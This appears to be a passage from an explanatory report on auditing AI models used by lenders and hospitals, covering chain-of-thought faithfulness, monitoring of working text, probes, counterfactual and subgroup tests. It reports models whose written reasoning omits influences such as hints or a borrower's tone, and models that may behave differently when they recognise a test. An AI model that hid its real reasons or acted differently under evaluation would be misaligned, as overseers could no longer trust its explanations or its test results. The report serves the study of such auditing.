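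*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways a model's written reasoning can mislead. The reasoning may include considerations that played no part in the answer, or omit something that did. In the late-fee case, the reasoning left out the borrower's tone, which affected the decision, and the missed payments it cited may have played no part.

Young's experiment tested for omissions by measuring how often a model's written reasoning acknowledged the influence of a hint that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size. Across the 12 models, the rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. An earlier experiment at Anthropic found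 rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a hint is partly a matter of judgment. Young searched for set phrases, then used a panel of three language models, and had another model check the results. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The gap between the best and worst models is much larger, but smaller differences between models may come from the method. The tests used multiple-choice questions and open-weight models, so the rates for a commercial model that answers borrowers could be quite different.

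A reviewer may also learn less if the lender keeps only the model's final answer and not its working text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search found references to the hint in 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. A reference to the hint may not show that it decided the answer, though, so 87.5% probably overstates how often the working text reveals the hint's influence.

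A model's explanations may be least likely to disclose a hidden influence when that influence appears to help. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A business that reviews the explanations for bad answers might therefore find them reassuring, while the reasons for good answers stay hidden.

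Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a model's working text can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it is incomplete and doesn't exactly match the model's internal process. If the text mentions the borrower's anger in 30 of 100 similar refusals, a reviewer who reads all 100 has strong evidence of a problem. If it never mentions anger, that is only weak evidence that tone played no part. Some language models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would with real customers.

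### How well the further tests work

Changing one input at a time gives the most direct evidence of what affects a decision. With a language model, the lender must also allow for variation between runs. Suppose the lender writes 200 requests in a polite and an angry version, and the two versions get different decisions in 24 cases. The model refuses only the angry version in 20 of these cases and only the polite version in the other four. If tone made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in 500 such tests.

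The test is harder to interpret when inputs normally change together. If the lender doubles an applicant's stated income but leaves her bank deposits unchanged, it creates an applicant unlike any in the model's training data. Removing a shortcut may also have no effect if another input carries the same information. For example, the shops on a bank statement can reveal where someone lives. A changed decision isn't always a fault, either. D'Amour and colleagues point out that kidney function varies through the day, so the time of a blood test has some medical meaning.

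**Results by subgroup.** Averages can hide poor performance in a small group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* cites Dutch analyses that found SCORE2, a European score for heart disease risk, performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

A gap between groups is not always a sign of error, however. *Prediction of Influenza Complications* reports that a model identified a larger share of high-risk White patients than of high-risk Black patients. When the researchers matched patients by age, the shares were 41.6% and 40.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A gap between White and Asian patients remained after matching, with shares of 40.0% and 26.4%.

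The lender must also choose what to compare, and *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns that the standard measures are not straightforward to apply. If 10% of one group and 5% of another would default, a perfect model would approve 90% of the first and 95% of the second. It would pass a test that compares error rates but fail one that requires equal approval rates. A subgroup test also can't correct a wrong target. The health-care algorithm passed when Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs by race, and failed only when they compared health.

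**Stress cases** can expose faults before the conditions that cause them occur, as the pixelated images and the new camera did. But passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions' accuracy differed by only about one percentage point on the ordinary test, but by much more on tests with spelling errors, added negations and other changes. A version's score on one of these tests was usually a poor guide to its score on a different kind.

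Each result also applies only to the version tested. A lender that retrains its model every month, as *PDx* does, has to repeat the tests each time. Someone must also think of the right scenario. A lender preparing for a recession in 2019 might well have tested higher unemployment, but probably not a recession in which credit scores went up.

**Checking the target against an independent measure.** Hospital records revealed the fault in the health-care algorithm. The independent measure need not cover everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group when collecting it for everyone would be too expensive. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method could identify the least biased of three possible targets in the health-care data using only 1,024 patients, or 3% of those available.

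The second measure may have the same weakness as the target. A patient who rarely sees a doctor has low costs and may also have few recorded diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this with laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score. But those results exist only for patients who have been tested. Borrowers in the worst financial trouble may also be the least likely to answer the lender's survey, in which case the survey would understate the problem.

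Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a language model computes internally. If the probe can predict the final answer long before the written reasoning ends, much of that reasoning may have had no effect on the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites a 2026 study that used probes to show that some models settle on an answer early and keep writing out reasoning.

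Probing a model's internal numbers could help expose a misleading explanation, but a lender that rents its model usually can't see those numbers. A probe can also find information that the model contains but doesn't use, so researchers have to alter that information and see whether the answer changes. Even complete access to the model would not show whether it was predicting the right target. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias because they knew that the algorithm predicted cost, but they needed the health records to discover that anyone was worse off.

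### Whether better measures would be enough

One reply is that many of these errors are hard to detect only because the business tracks too little. The health-care algorithm supports this view, since a hospital that had reported chronic conditions by score and race each year could have found the gap without any new technique.

The same applies to part of the lender's problem after the factory closures. A monthly chart comparing missed first payments with the number the model predicted might reveal the change within weeks. It would also show a rise that affected both models, which the live split does not detect. These measures cost little, and a lender should have them before it pays for anything more elaborate.

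But someone still has to think of the right measure, and the health-care industry had compared its algorithms on cost because cost seemed reasonable and the data were easy to get. Better measures also help less with shortcuts, which produce no bad outcomes to count until conditions change. They may not help at all with the late fee, because every refusal complies with the policy and every stated reason is true. To learn that tone affected the decisions, the lender would have to record the tone of each message or send the same request twice in different words.
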